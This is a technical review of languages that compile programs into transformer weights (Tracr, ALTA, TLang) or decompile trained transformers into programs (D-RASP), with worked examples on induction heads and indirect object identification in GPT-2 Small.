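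The finished model has two attention layers and two MLP layers. The first attention layer does nothing, because the architecture has to start with attention and the program doesn't need it yet. The first MLP writes `is_x`, the second attention layer writes `frac_prevs`, and the last MLP does nothing.

### Craft

Craft names the rows and columns of a weight matrix instead of numbering them. It describes the residual stream as a vector space whose basis directions have labels such as `tokens:a`, `indices:2` or `is_x`, and it defines each component by the labels it reads and writes. Lindner and colleagues compare Craft to assembly language, one small step above machine code. Craft does not depend on how a particular library arranges its matrices, so only step 6 has to change for a different implementation.

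Craft encodes each variable as either categorical or numerical. A categorical variable has one direction for each possible value and is stored as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the direction of the current value and 0 in the others. A numerical variable has a single direction, which is scaled by the variable's value. Variables are categorical unless the programmer marks them as numerical.

After the last layer, part of the stream for "xacx" looks like this:

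```
               x     a     c     x
tokens:a       0     1     0     0
tokens:c       0     0     1     0
tokens:x       1     0     0     1
indices:0      1     0     0     0
indices:1      0     1     0     0
one            1     1     1     1
is_x           1     0     0     1
frac_prevs     1    1/2   1/3   1/2
```

The full stream has 14 directions. Twelve encode the input, including the constant `one` and a direction for the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. The other two are `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

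Attention now looks up each score in a grid, the query-key matrix. For `prevs`, the matrix has a 1 wherever the key's index is no greater than the query's, and a 0 elsewhere. The BOS token scores 1/2. Tracr multiplies all the scores by 100 before the softmax, so at the c in "xacx", the first three letters score 100, BOS scores 50 and the final x scores 0. The three letters receive a third of the weight each, and BOS receives less than 10^-21. BOS stands in for an empty selection, because softmax weights must sum to 1 even when the selector chooses nothing. At such a position, BOS would have the highest score and receive nearly all the weight.

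Tracr also uses BOS to implement `selector_width`, which counts the tokens a selector chooses. BOS always gets the same attention score as a selected token, and the head copies a 1 from BOS and a 0 from every other token. If the selector chooses two tokens, the head averages one 1 and two 0s to get 1/3, and an MLP recovers the count as 1/(1/3) − 1 = 2.

### What the types permit and forbid

The encodings determine which operations are possible:

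| Use | Categorical | Numerical |
|---|---|---|
| Key or query in a selector | yes | no |
| Copying from one position | yes | yes |
| Averaging over several positions | no | yes |
| Elementwise function | exact lookup table | approximation in small steps |

Averaging the one-hot vectors for the tokens a and c gives half of each, which does not encode any token, whereas averaging the numbers 1 and 0 gives 1/2, which is still a valid number. A program that sorts by a computed position needs that position as a categorical variable because a selector has to use it.

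Tracr also forbids combining selectors with "and" or "or", which RASP allows. Suppose two selectors each give a score of 1 to the tokens they choose. Adding the scores gives 2 to tokens that both choose and 1 to tokens that only one chooses. "Or" should weight all of these tokens equally, but after the scores are multiplied by 100, the softmax gives almost all the weight to the tokens with a 2. Lindner and colleagues proved that, with the variables in separate subspaces, no single attention matrix can compute "or" except in very limited cases. A programmer can get around this by creating a variable for pairs of values, but combining a variable with 50 values and one with 20 then takes 1,000 directions. Lindner and colleagues still compiled programs for all of Weiss and colleagues' tasks, after rewriting a few.

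The separate subspaces also make static slicing useful. A static slice of a trained transformer leaves out almost nothing, but in the Craft model for `frac_prevs`, the working attention head has weights of exactly zero on `tokens:a` and `tokens:c`. An analyst can read the dependencies from the weights, and no variable can interfere with another.

### Squeezing a compiled model

Giving every variable its own directions wastes space, and trained models probably don't do it. Lindner and colleagues therefore compressed their compiled models to see which variables would share directions. They placed one matrix between the residual stream and all the components. Every write passed through it into a smaller stream, and every read passed back through its transpose. They trained only this matrix, so that the final output and each layer's output matched the original model's.

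The `frac_prevs` model worked essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with 14, and began to deteriorate below that. At 8 dimensions, the variables fared differently:

- `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, which the task requires, mostly kept dimensions of their own.
- `tokens:a`, `tokens:b` and `tokens:c` disappeared, since the program never needs to tell them apart.
- The position directions, only one of which is active at a time, overlapped like the rare features in Elhage and colleagues' toy models of superposition.
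- `is_x` and `tokens:x` partly shared a direction. They carry almost the same information, although `is_x` is empty until the first MLP has run.

A standard method, principal component analysis, did not separate the necessary variables from the unnecessary ones in this way.

Lindner and colleagues also compressed a model compiled from a sorting program. The program counts how many tokens are smaller than each token and uses the count as that token's destination. For 30, 10, 20, the counts are 2, 0, 1, so 10 moves to the front. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the destination variable, which the compiled model stores as a one-hot vector and the compressed model appears to store as a single number.

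So training changed the type of a variable, even though it could adjust only one matrix and the loss penalised departures from the original layers. Match accuracy would not have revealed the change, because the outputs were right. The researchers found it by inspecting activations, and recognised it because they knew from the program what each layer should contain. They call the result both a setback and an opportunity, since the compiler's labels no longer describe the compressed model exactly.

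### Loops and learnability in ALTA

RASP has no loops, and Tracr's lookup tables grow quickly when a function has several inputs. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) addresses both limitations. An ALTA program applies the same layer repeatedly, so each pass is one iteration of a loop. The program can stop once a chosen variable reaches a chosen value.

Their example decides whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Each position has a parity bit, which starts as the input bit, and a flag that says whether the bit is final. At first only position 0 has its flag set. On every pass, a position whose left neighbour is final combines the neighbour's parity with its own and sets its flag:

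| | Parity bits | Final flags |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| After pass 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| After pass 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The last bit is 0, so the number of ones is even.

ALTA adds a third type, the set variable, whose vector can contain several 1s, so a position can use it to select any key in the set. ALTA also has an undefined value, which a head outputs if it is copying a categorical value and finds no match or more than one. The interpreter stops with an error as soon as a later step uses that value. This alerts the programmer to a mistake that the compiled weights would turn into a meaningless vector.

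ALTA writes the MLP as a list of rules of the form "if these variables have these values, set that variable". Only combinations that appear in a rule take up space in the compiled MLP. For SCAN, a benchmark that translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, the program's variables have more than 10^60 possible combinations of values, yet the compiled MLP needs fewer than 2,000 hidden units. The compiled model solved every SCAN example, using up to 512 layers.

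The rules also help analyse why a transformer that can represent an algorithm may fail to learn it. Shaw and colleagues call a set of rules minimal for a training set if removing any rule, or any condition in a rule, would change some output on the training data. Another parity program counts all the ones in one step and then looks up whether the count is odd. If no training string has more than 20 ones, the rule for a count of 23 never applies, so deleting it changes no training output and the rules are not minimal. Shaw and colleagues proved that, at least when one weight changes at a time, the compiled MLP weights are a strict local optimum of a suitable training loss if and only if the rules are minimal. Even when such an optimum exists, training may fail to find it.

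They tested this with strings of up to 20 bits for training and 21 to 40 for testing. In each case they removed whatever the training data did not require and ran the reduced program:

| Program | Reduced program on longer strings |
|---|---|
| Step by step, with absolute positions | fails |
| Step by step, with relative positions | works at every length |
| Count the ones, then look up | works unless there are more ones than in training |

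Next they trained MLPs to reproduce each program's intermediate values and compiled the rest of the model. The trained models generalised in the same way as the reduced programs, so the analysis had predicted their behaviour on longer inputs before training and without using activations.

However, this prediction depends on knowing which program the model is learning. When Shaw and colleagues trained several kinds of transformer only on inputs and outputs, all of them behaved like the counting program. The reduced version of that program has 31 rules, while the step-by-step version that works at every length has 7, so the models favoured the program that needs fewer layers over the one with fewer rules. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) defined RASP-L, a restricted RASP for models that see only earlier tokens. According to Shaw and colleagues, it also proposed that transformers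 tend to learn the simplest RASP program that fits the data. The parity result doesn't refute this proposal, because a count of ALTA rules is a different measure of simplicity.

### Arrays in PARAT, queries in QKVL

Tracr's two encodings are awkward for algorithms that work with vectors. In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem when they tried to write a logic solver for Tracr, so they built PARAT. Its programs look like NumPy, Python's array library, and each variable can have any number of columns. PARAT stores a position in one column, whereas Tracr gives every possible position its own direction.

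The solver handles formulas made of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and has to decide whether some assignment satisfies all the clauses at once. It represents a clause by six numbers, one for each of the statements A, B, C, not-A, not-B and not-C, with a 1 for the statements in the clause. A second vector has a 1 for every statement that the current assignment has not made false. If A is false, B is true and C is undecided, the vectors are:

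```
              A   B   C   not-A  not-B  not-C
clause        1   0   1     0      1      0
not false     0   1   1     1      0      1
```

Their dot product is 1, so only one statement in the clause can still be true, and the solver deduces that C must be true. A product of 0 would mean that the assignment contradicts the clause. Attention computes many dot products in parallel, so one pass of the model can check every clause.

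The compiled model writes its guesses, deductions and reversals as tokens until it reaches an answer. It decided every formula correctly in 51 datasets, each containing 2,000 formulas with 4 to 20 variables. In some of these datasets, the formulas came in pairs that differed by a single token, one satisfiable and the other not. Pan and colleagues also let a programmer run the code at three stages: as written, after its reduction to basic operations, and as a finished transformer. A mistake that first appears at the second stage must come from the reduction. This flexibility comes with less informative types than Craft's. A reader can learn what the columns mean from Craft's labels, but not from a type like "an array with six columns".

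*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) adds an intermediate language between the source program and the weights. In its Transformer Production Framework, the source language is PSL, and a program is a list of productions, which are rules that pair a condition with an action. One compiler translates PSL into QKVL, a language for an abstract machine that works like a transformer but uses symbols in place of numbers. A second compiler translates QKVL into the weights of a transformer that has no MLPs and uses all-or-nothing attention.

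In this design, each layer corresponds to a production. Matching queries with keys tests the production's condition, and the values that attention returns carry out its action. A query can specify several variables at once, whereas in Tracr they must first be combined into one. RASP's variables are steps in a calculation, while those in the production framework describe a symbol in the prompt, such as which part of a template it belongs to. The framework's main task is to infer a template from one example and apply it to new symbols. For instance, given that "the program was translated by a compiler" becomes "translated (a compiler, the program)", it must convert another sentence in the same way. Smolensky and colleagues proved that PSL can express any computable function, but they leave open whether trained language models do anything similar.

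### Do compiled models resemble trained ones?

Tracr's models are easier to read because their attention is nearly all-or-nothing, they have no layer normalisation, and their variables don't share directions. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that one can interpret such a model just by looking at its residual stream, because every variable lines up with a coordinate. Recovering the program from a Tracr model therefore doesn't show that a decompiler can do more than activation inspection.

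Layer normalisation would rescale a numerical variable by an amount that depends on what else the stream contained, so a value of 1 could become 0.4 in one place and 0.6 in another. It would also rescale a one-hot vector, but the largest entry would remain the largest. A compiler that supported layer normalisation would have to correct for the scale or avoid storing numbers as lengths.

RASP's outputs also fit language models poorly, because a RASP program produces a definite answer at each position. A language model produces probabilities, and many of its components only make some tokens more or less likely. Neither Tracr nor ALTA can express such shifts in probability.

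Lindner and colleagues reply that a better compiler could remove many of the differences. It could rotate the residual stream so that variables no longer line up with coordinates, or compress it so that variables share directions. Rotation is easy and leaves the program intact, but a probe can still find separate directions for the variables. Compression is more realistic, but it changed how the sorting model encoded a variable. Making a compiled model more like a trained one leaves its makers less certain that it still runs the source program.

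They also reply that passing a test on compiled models is a minimum requirement for an interpretability method, since a method that can't find a known, simple mechanism is unlikely to find an unknown one. An exception would be a method that relies on properties that only trained models have. Other researchers have since used compiled models as ground truth for circuit discovery and as examples for training decompilers.

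Weiss and colleagues found attention patterns close to the all-or-nothing selectors of their RASP programs in transformers trained on reversal and on counting letters. On three harder tasks, they added a training signal that rewarded the RASP program's attention patterns. The models then exceeded 99% accuracy with patterns similar to the program's. Ordinary transformers can therefore learn such patterns, but on the harder tasks the researchers trained them explicitly to do so.

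A compiled component can also be useful when compiled models as a whole don't resemble trained ones. Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing part of a trained network with compiled code and checking whether the network still works. They cite a 2023 study of a small transformer trained on modular addition, in which replacing components with idealised versions of what they seemed to compute could improve performance. Tracr compiles only whole models, so it would need changes for this use.

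## TLang, a low-level language whose variables are features

A language for describing trained models has to allow for messier arrangements than those Tracr produces. Rousell's *A Low-Level Representation for Transformer Computation* proposes such a language, called TLang. Its variables are features, which may overlap, and each of its two operations corresponds to a single attention head or a single neuron.

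Noah Rousell wrote the paper at Brown University, almost certainly in the spring of 2026. The paper is undated, but it cites work from February 2026 and contains a link timestamped 9 May. Brown's computer science department listed Rousell among its prize-winning graduating seniors later that month (Brown CS, 2026).

Rousell complains that researchers describe circuits in an improvised mixture of prose, algebra and diagrams. One example is the usual account of indirect object identification, the name task from the edge-pruning tests. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". In the usual account, "name mover" heads attend to earlier names that other heads have not marked, and copy them. The account does not specify how a head recognises a name or what copying consists of. A loose account can also miss part of the mechanism.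 For example, the standard account of induction heads explained only 35% of their benefit under causal scrubbing. Rousell hopes that a formal language would let a machine measure how well a written circuit matches a model, and would give decompilers something to translate into.

### Features, expressions, neurons and heads

TLang programs have four basic parts:

- A Feature is a named direction in the residual stream. Its value at a position is the dot product of that direction with the stream. The programmer can also set its value for each input token and its effect on each token's output score, which are both 0 by default.
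- An Expr (short for expression) is a weighted sum of Features, such as `f1 + 0.5 * f2`. It describes a direction that a component reads from or writes to.
- A Neuron has an input Expr, a threshold and an output Expr. If the input exceeds the threshold, the neuron writes the output Expr multiplied by the excess.
- A Head has a list of query-key pairs, which determine where it attends, and a list of channels. Each channel reads one Expr at the attended position and writes another at the current position. This follows the two-part form of Elhage and colleagues.

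Rousell's introductory program predicts a name when the current and previous tokens are both names. A head copies the value of "is a name" from the previous token into a second feature at the current position. A neuron then adds the two features and applies a threshold of 1. With two names it writes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and with only one name it writes nothing.

To compile an Expr, put the directions of its Features in the columns of a matrix F and its coefficients in a list c. The Expr becomes the vector v = Fc, and the compiler places these vectors in the weight matrices:

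```
query-key pair:  W_Q rows      cos(φ) q       and  sin(φ) q
                 W_K rows      cos(φ + ψ) k   and  sin(φ + ψ) k
channel:         W_V row       v_in
                 W_O column    v_out
neuron:          W_up row      n_in,  with bias -threshold
                 W_down column n_out
```

Here q and k are the vectors for the query and key Exprs, and the angles φ and ψ account for relative position. The product W_O W_V is the sum of the channels, so each channel adds one rule to the head for what to read and what to write.

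Suppose the stream has only three numbers and the features "previous token is a name", "current token is a name" and "predict a name" lie along its axes. The neuron's row in W_up is then (1, 1, 0), its bias is −1, and its column in W_down is (0, 0, 1).

The compiler chooses directions at right angles by default, but a programmer who wants superposition can specify overlapping ones. If the two input features were 72 degrees apart, like neighbouring arrows in the earlier example, a single name would give readings of 1 and 0.31, and the neuron would write 0.31 when it should write nothing. TLang can therefore express the kind of interference that Craft rules out.

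### Attending to the previous token

Most current language models represent position with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate each query and key according to its position. As Wendler explains in *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)* (2025), the rotation acts on a head's dimensions two at a time, and each pair turns at its own rate θ. The query at position m turns by mθ and the key at position n by nθ, so their dot product depends on the distance between the two positions.

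A query-key pair in TLang specifies a query Expr, a key Expr, a pair of dimensions and the offset ψ. Only the difference between the two angles matters, so TLang sets φ to 0. The weight rows then give this attention score to a key d positions back, where q and k now stand for the values of the two Exprs:

```
score = q × k × cos(dθ − ψ)
```

With ψ equal to θ, the score peaks at d = 1, the previous token. For a head that should always look there, q and k can be multiples of a feature that is 1 at every position. If their product is 10, pairs that turn at 1 and 0.1 radians per token give these scores:

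| Positions back | θ = 1 | θ = 0.1 | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 10.0 | 15.4 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 10.0 | 15.4 |
| 7 | 9.6 | 8.3 | 17.9 |

The faster pair completes a rotation roughly every six tokens, so on its own it gives the previous token only 1.5 times the weight of the token seven back. Adding the slower pair raises this ratio to about 8.5. A larger multiplier sharpens the pattern further. Attending to the previous token thus depends on several frequencies, which TLang's helper function `n_tokens_back` hides from the programmer.

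When position doesn't matter, the compiler uses the slowest pairs available, with no offset. These pairs barely rotate over the length of an ordinary text. Rousell cites evidence that trained models also put information that should not depend on position into their slowest dimensions.

### Shapes as types

A single direction suits a property that is more or less present. For other properties, Rousell cites studies in which models arranged related values in a geometric shape. The months of the year lie on a circle, so the same rotation leads from each month to the next. Categories such as kinds of animal sit at the corners of a polytope, which is a polygon or polyhedron generalized to any number of dimensions. Continuous quantities lie along a curve that bends through several dimensions. TLang has a type for polytopes and another for curves, and the compiler lowers both to single directions.

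A Categorical variable has one Feature for each category, in a subspace whose dimension the programmer chooses. Its `all` method lists these Features, so the programmer can make a head copy the whole variable without writing a line for each category. The `match` method creates a query-key pair for each category, so a head attends where two variables have the same value.

A Range variable places the numbers 0 to N − 1 on a curve made of k circles:

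```
R[c] = (√λ1 cos θ1c, √λ1 sin θ1c, ..., √λk cos θkc, √λk sin θkc)
       with θp = 2πp / N

R[a] · R[b] = λ1 cos θ1(a − b) + ... + λk cos θk(a − b)
```

The dot product depends only on the difference between a and b. The programmer chooses how quickly it should fall as they move apart, by default along a bell curve, and this determines the λs. For N = 12 and λs that add up to 1, a second circle of equal weight narrows the peak:

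| Difference | One circle | Two circles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.00 | −0.50 |

Rousell's example has one Range for the number of characters in a line and another for the line's width. Each covers 150 values with four circles, so it lowers to 8 directions instead of the 150 a one-hot encoding would need. A head finds where the two differ by 5 by rotating one curve before comparing it with the other. Using so few directions makes neighbouring numbers hard to tell apart. Even with four equal λs, the dot product of 50 and 51 is 99% of that of 50 with itself, so the head needs a large multiplier to separate them.

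TLang's shapes are mostly shorthand. They are lowered to ordinary Features, so an Expr can add part of a line width to part of a letter. In Craft, the language of Lindner and colleagues, types also prohibit some operations.

### Induction in two heads

The induction circuit completes A B … A with B. In abbreviated form, Rousell's program is:

```
previous-token head
    attend to:  the position 1 token back
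    copy:       token -> prev

induction head
    attend to:  positions whose prev equals the current token
    copy:       token -> predict
```

All three variables are Categorical, and `predict` raises the output score of the token it contains. On the string A B C A, with a start token in front, the variables are:

| Position | token | prev |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | – |
| 1 | A | start |
| 2 | B | A |
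| 3 | C | B |
| 4 | A | C |

At position 4, the induction head attends to position 2, where `prev` is A, and copies B. Without the start token, the first A would have no earlier token to attend to, so softmax would put all its weight on A itself and A's `prev` would be A. The induction head would then match two positions and split its output between A and B. The usual description of the circuit does not cover this case.

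When Rousell compiled and ran the program, B scored 1.04 and other letters scored −0.04. These scores are consistent with representing the 26 letters as equally spaced unit vectors in 25 dimensions, where the dot product of any two is −1/25. The compiled model therefore has some interference, though it is small and the same for every letter.

The printed code contains two errors. According to a comment, `match` takes its first variable from the key and its second from the query. With that order, the induction head would attend to copies of the previous token and predict C instead of B on A B C A. Both circuits in the paper need the opposite order. A test on A B A would not reveal the mistake, because either order gives B. The listing also lacks the setting that connects `predict` to the output scores, although the reported run includes those scores. Running the code would have exposed both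 errors, but Rousell published the paper first, with the library and experiment code to follow.

### The duplicate-token head

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small to 26 attention heads in seven classes. The main steps use three of these classes. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", attend mostly to the first one, and signal that the name is a repeat. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this signal to the end of the sentence. Name mover heads then attend less to "John" and copy the remaining name, "Mary".

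Rousell's version has one head for each of these steps. The duplicate-token head was awkward to write because every token is a copy of itself. If the head attends to every copy of the current token and writes a 1 into a feature called `is_dup`, then for a word with no earlier copy it attends only to that word and writes the same 1 as it would for a repeat.

The solution uses the start token as a counterweight. The head gives equal scores to the start token, the current token and any earlier copies, and so divides its attention evenly among them. One channel writes 3 whatever the head attends to, while another writes −6 times the share on the start token:

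| Occurrence of the word | Share on the start token | Written to `is_dup` |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 3 − 6/2 = 0 |
| Second | 1/3 | 3 − 6/3 = 1 |
| Third | 1/4 | 3 − 6/4 = 1.5 |

The constants 3 and −6 are the only ones that give 0 for a new word and 1 for a first repeat.

Wang and colleagues describe what the heads do at the second "John", which is a duplicate. In their summary, they do not explain how the heads avoid raising the same signal at "store" or "drink". A TLang program has to specify this, or the compiled model gives wrong outputs. Rousell designed the counterweight used here, and someone would still have to examine GPT-2 Small to learn whether its heads use a similar one.

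The design is also sensitive to small errors. If the start token's attention score were lower than the others by 1, a new word would receive 1.39, more than the program assigns to a true repeat. The multipliers make the scores about 100 in Rousell's code (before the usual scaling), so the design works only if the scores are almost exactly equal. Values in a trained network are rarely that precise.

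### The rest of the circuit, and where GPT-2 differs

In Rousell's run on the store sentence, "to" is also repeated, so the S-inhibition head at the end splits its attention between "John" and "to" and writes 0.5 for each into the variable `suppress`. The name mover head gives every name a score of 100 and subtracts 100 times its suppression, which leaves Mary with 100 and each John with 50. After softmax, almost all the attention is on Mary. The head recognises names because the program includes a list of them and sets a feature to 1 for each, so the answer to Rousell's question about name movers is built into the program as an assumption.

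The published program completes "When Mary and John went to the store near the park by the lake, John gave a drink to" with "John", a possibly unintended result. The third "the" has an `is_dup` of 1.5, while the second "John" has 1. The S-inhibition head multiplies these values by 100 and therefore attends almost entirely to the third "the", so nothing suppresses John. Mary and John then have equal scores, but John occurs twice and receives two-thirds of the attention. This result follows from the code's arithmetic alone, and researchers can try the same sentence on GPT-2 Small.

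Rousell's program also predicts a tie between the two names when both are repeated, as in "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to". In this example, `suppress` holds a third each for Mary, John and "to". In *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm...*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the trained GPT-2 Small preferred the right name in 94.5% of 128 such sentences, compared with 95.4% when the park had a neutral name like "Cedar".

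The model's duplicate-token heads responded to the extra "Mary", directing a little over half of their attention to the first "Mary". But the S-inhibition heads still attended mostly to the second "John", so something besides a duplication flag must guide them. The post reports attention patterns but no interventions, so it does not identify what that is. Wang and colleagues' duplicate-token heads write the position of the earlier copy, while Rousell's flag records only whether a token is a duplicate. Nobody has shown that this extra information explains the S-inhibition heads' behavior.

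The three-step algorithm in Wang and colleagues' paper has the same gap, because removing every repeated name from this sentence leaves no names. Translation into TLang replaces the gap with a definite prediction. Showing that the prediction was wrong took ordinary tests on the model, which did not require TLang.

### Three heads and twenty-six

Rousell wrote both programs by hand from published accounts, without extracting any part of them from a trained model's weights. Rousell showed each compiled model's output on an example but did not report accuracy over a set of prompts. The experiments did not include a crowded set of overlapping features, random noise, or several heads sharing one function. Rousell lists heads sharing a function, compression, and the noise left by training as problems that need further abstractions and tools.

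GPT-2 Small has all these complications. Wang and colleagues found several name mover heads, which gave the right name an average of 0.59 of their attention, while the compiled head gives it nearly all of its attention. Other heads push the output away from the right name. Backup name movers take over only when an experimenter disables the regular ones. Rousell's program contains no neurons, but GPT-2 Small could not do the task when Wang and colleagues disabled every MLP after the first.

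The three-head program isn't the shortest solution. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained small models from scratch on a symbolic version of the task and found that one layer with two heads could solve it. Since several quite different programs can solve the task, a compiled program that gets the right answers is weak evidence about how GPT-2 gets them.

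Writing programs into weights has become fairly routine. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) cites projects that compiled a processor into Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model. To describe a trained model in TLang, a researcher would have to work in the opposite direction, from weights to a program, and find the features first. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, calls features hypotheses about the variables a model uses. A TLang description based on a wrong hypothesis would still be wrong, however precise its notation.

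### When a complete description is longer than the weights

Rousell designed TLang to express any transformer that uses rotary embeddings and ReLU. This excludes GPT-2 Small, which uses neither, and TLang has no operation for layer normalisation. Transformers within its range are easy to express. If each coordinate of the residual stream is declared as a Feature, every neuron becomes one valid Neuron statement. For a model the size of GPT-2 Small, that gives 36,864 statements with 1,536 coefficients each. The program would reproduce the MLPs exactly but would be no easier to read than the weight matrices.

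Features with recognisable meanings should make each statement clearer, but they usually outnumber coordinates, so a complete program may need more coefficients. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measured this increase in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Replacing the MLP with a transcoder and writing out a separate weight for every direct interaction between tokens, positions, features and output scores produced about 331 million weights.

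Many of these weights are by-products of superposition. For the token "IN", the largest direct weight on an output score raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. When Turner and colleagues removed the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output, the model's loss rose by only 0.01. But when they kept just 1%, about as many weights as the original model had parameters, predictions became much worse. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights improved the predictions on average. A TLang program that wrote this model out feature by feature would likewise have to be either very long or inaccurate.

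Turner and colleagues suspect that the remedy is a better set of variables, perhaps one that groups tokens by language or part of speech. Categorical and Range are attempts at such groupings. If a model does compare two line lengths on a curve, one line using `match` replaces a table of coefficients. But that shorter description comes from a discovery about the model's geometry. The studies that Rousell cites for circles, polytopes and curves made those discoveries by examining models' internal representations, before TLang existed.

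A trained head's dimensions also limit how many categories it can match. In the compiler's equations, each category in a `match` takes two of the head's dimensions, so matching 26 letters takes 52. GPT-2 Small has 64-dimensional heads and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A head of that size cannot give each token its own category, so a faithful program for it would have to state which tokens the head confuses and by how much.

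## Translating a trained transformer into a program

A TLang program describes a model in terms of features, which someone has to find first. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) start with two variables whose meaning is certain, the token at each position and the position itself. They rewrite a small trained transformer as a very long program over these variables that produces the same outputs. They then remove every part that has little effect on the outputs, which leaves three lines for some models.

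### D-RASP

The language D-RASP (for "decompiled RASP") has variables and selectors like RASP, but it uses a real transformer's softmax attention instead of true-or-false selection. An activation variable holds a vector at each position, and the program declares how many entries the vector has. Two of these variables exist from the start. `token` has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token at that position and 0 elsewhere. `pos` encodes the position in the same way, with one entry for each position up to the longest input the model accepts. A selector variable holds a score for every pair of positions.

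Programs build everything else with four operations:

- `select(q, k, op=A)` scores each pair of a query position i and a key position s as q(i)ᵀ A k(s). If both variables are one-hot, this looks up a single entry in the table A. A version without q scores each key in the same way for every query.
- `aggregate(s, v)` adds up the selectors in s, applies softmax over the current and earlier positions, and averages v with the resulting weights. Without selectors, every visible position gets the same weight.
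- `element_wise_op(v1, v2, ...)` applies some function at each position separately, as an MLP does.
- `project(v, op=A)` turns a variable into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The sum of these scores determines the prediction.

The declared dimensions act as types. If the query is `token` and the key is `pos`, the table must have a row for every token and a column for every position, so each entry specifies how strongly one token attends to one position. A transformer's own query and key matrices have no such labels.

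One extracted program finds the most frequent letter in a string:

```
1  a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
2  logits1    = project(a1, op=(inp==out))
3  prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

When the input is "obro" between a start token (BOS) and a separator (SEP), `a1` at the separator is 2/6 for o and 1/6 each for b, r, BOS and SEP. Line 2 scores each letter in proportion to its share of `a1` and ignores the special tokens, so the prediction is o.

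### One layer, translated exactly

Consider a transformer with one layer and one head. The residual stream at position i starts as the sum of a learned token vector and a learned position vector, or E token(i) + P pos(i). Multiplying out the head's attention score gives four terms:

```
score(i, s) = (E token(i) + P pos(i))ᵀ QᵀK (E token(s) + P pos(s))

            =  token(i)ᵀ [EᵀQᵀKE] token(s)     (s1)
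            +  token(i)ᵀ [EᵀQᵀKP] pos(s)       (s2)
            +  pos(i)ᵀ   [PᵀQᵀKE] token(s)     (s3)
            +  pos(i)ᵀ   [PᵀQᵀKP] pos(s)       (s4)
```

Q and K are the head's query and key matrices. Each bracket is a fixed table computed from the weights, and each line becomes one `select` statement. For example, if the residual stream is a single number, QᵀK is 1, the query's token and position contribute 2 and 1, and the key's contribute 1 and 4, then the score is (2 + 1) × (1 + 4) = 15. The four terms give the same total, 2 + 8 + 1 + 4 = 15.

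The head now averages the stream with the softmax weights w. An average of sums is a sum of averages, so this splits as well, with V standing for the head's output-value matrix:

```
output(i) = V × sum over s of w(i, s) (E token(s) + P pos(s))
          = VE a1(i) + VP a2(i)
```

Here `a1` is the weighted average of `token`, which shows what mixture of tokens the head attended to, and `a2` is the weighted average of `pos`. The MLP reads a fixed combination of `token`, `pos`, `a1` and `a2`, so one elementwise operation covers it. The output stage is linear and needs one `project` for each variable. With U for the matrix that turns the stream into scores, the complete program is:

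```
s1 = select(q=token, k=token, op=EᵀQᵀKE)
s2 = select(q=token, k=pos,   op=EᵀQᵀKP)
s3 = select(q=pos,   k=token, op=PᵀQᵀKE)
s4 = select(q=pos,   k=pos,   op=PᵀQᵀKP)

a1 = aggregate(v=token, s=s1+s2+s3+s4)
a2 = aggregate(v=pos,   s=s1+s2+s3+s4)
m  = element_wise_op(token, pos, a1, a2)

logits1 = project(token, op=UE)
logits2 = project(pos,   op=UP)
logits3 = project(a1,    op=UVE)
logits4 = project(a2,    op=UVP)
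logits5 = project(m,     op=U)
prediction = softmax(logits1 + ... + logits5)
```

Huang and colleagues prove by induction over layers that every GPT-2-style transformer with linear layer normalisation, whatever its depth, has a D-RASP program with exactly the same outputs. The transformer's weights directly determine the program's tables. They also prove that the residual stream at each layer is a linear function of the program's variables.

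Each variable corresponds to a path as Elhage and colleagues define it. They had to record the attention patterns from a run and hold them fixed, whereas the `select` statements compute the patterns for any input. MLPs remain an obstacle because the output of an MLP starts a new variable with as many entries as the residual stream, and those entries have no labels.

The exact program is no easier to understand than the weights. In each layer, every head needs a selector for each pair of existing variables and an aggregate for each single one. For models with four heads per layer, and with a separate MLP operation for each input (a step described below), the published formula gives:

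| Layers | Variables | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 56 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 16,201,616 |

The width of the residual stream doesn't appear in the formula, because the multiplication absorbs it into the tables. Earlier translations of transformers into logic usually wrote a formula for each dimension of the stream, so a wider model produced a longer translation even if it computed the same thing.

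### The assumption about layer normalisation

The only nonlinear step in layer normalisation is the division by the standard deviation of the vector's entries. It is nonlinear because the divisor depends on the vector. For example, (1, −1) and (2, −2) have standard deviations of 1 and 2, so both become (1, −1). The theorem requires a fixed divisor. With a divisor of 1.5, the two vectors would become (0.67, −0.67) and (1.33, −1.33). Using a fixed divisor is therefore a safe approximation only if the standard deviation hardly varies or the rest of the model is insensitive to the difference.

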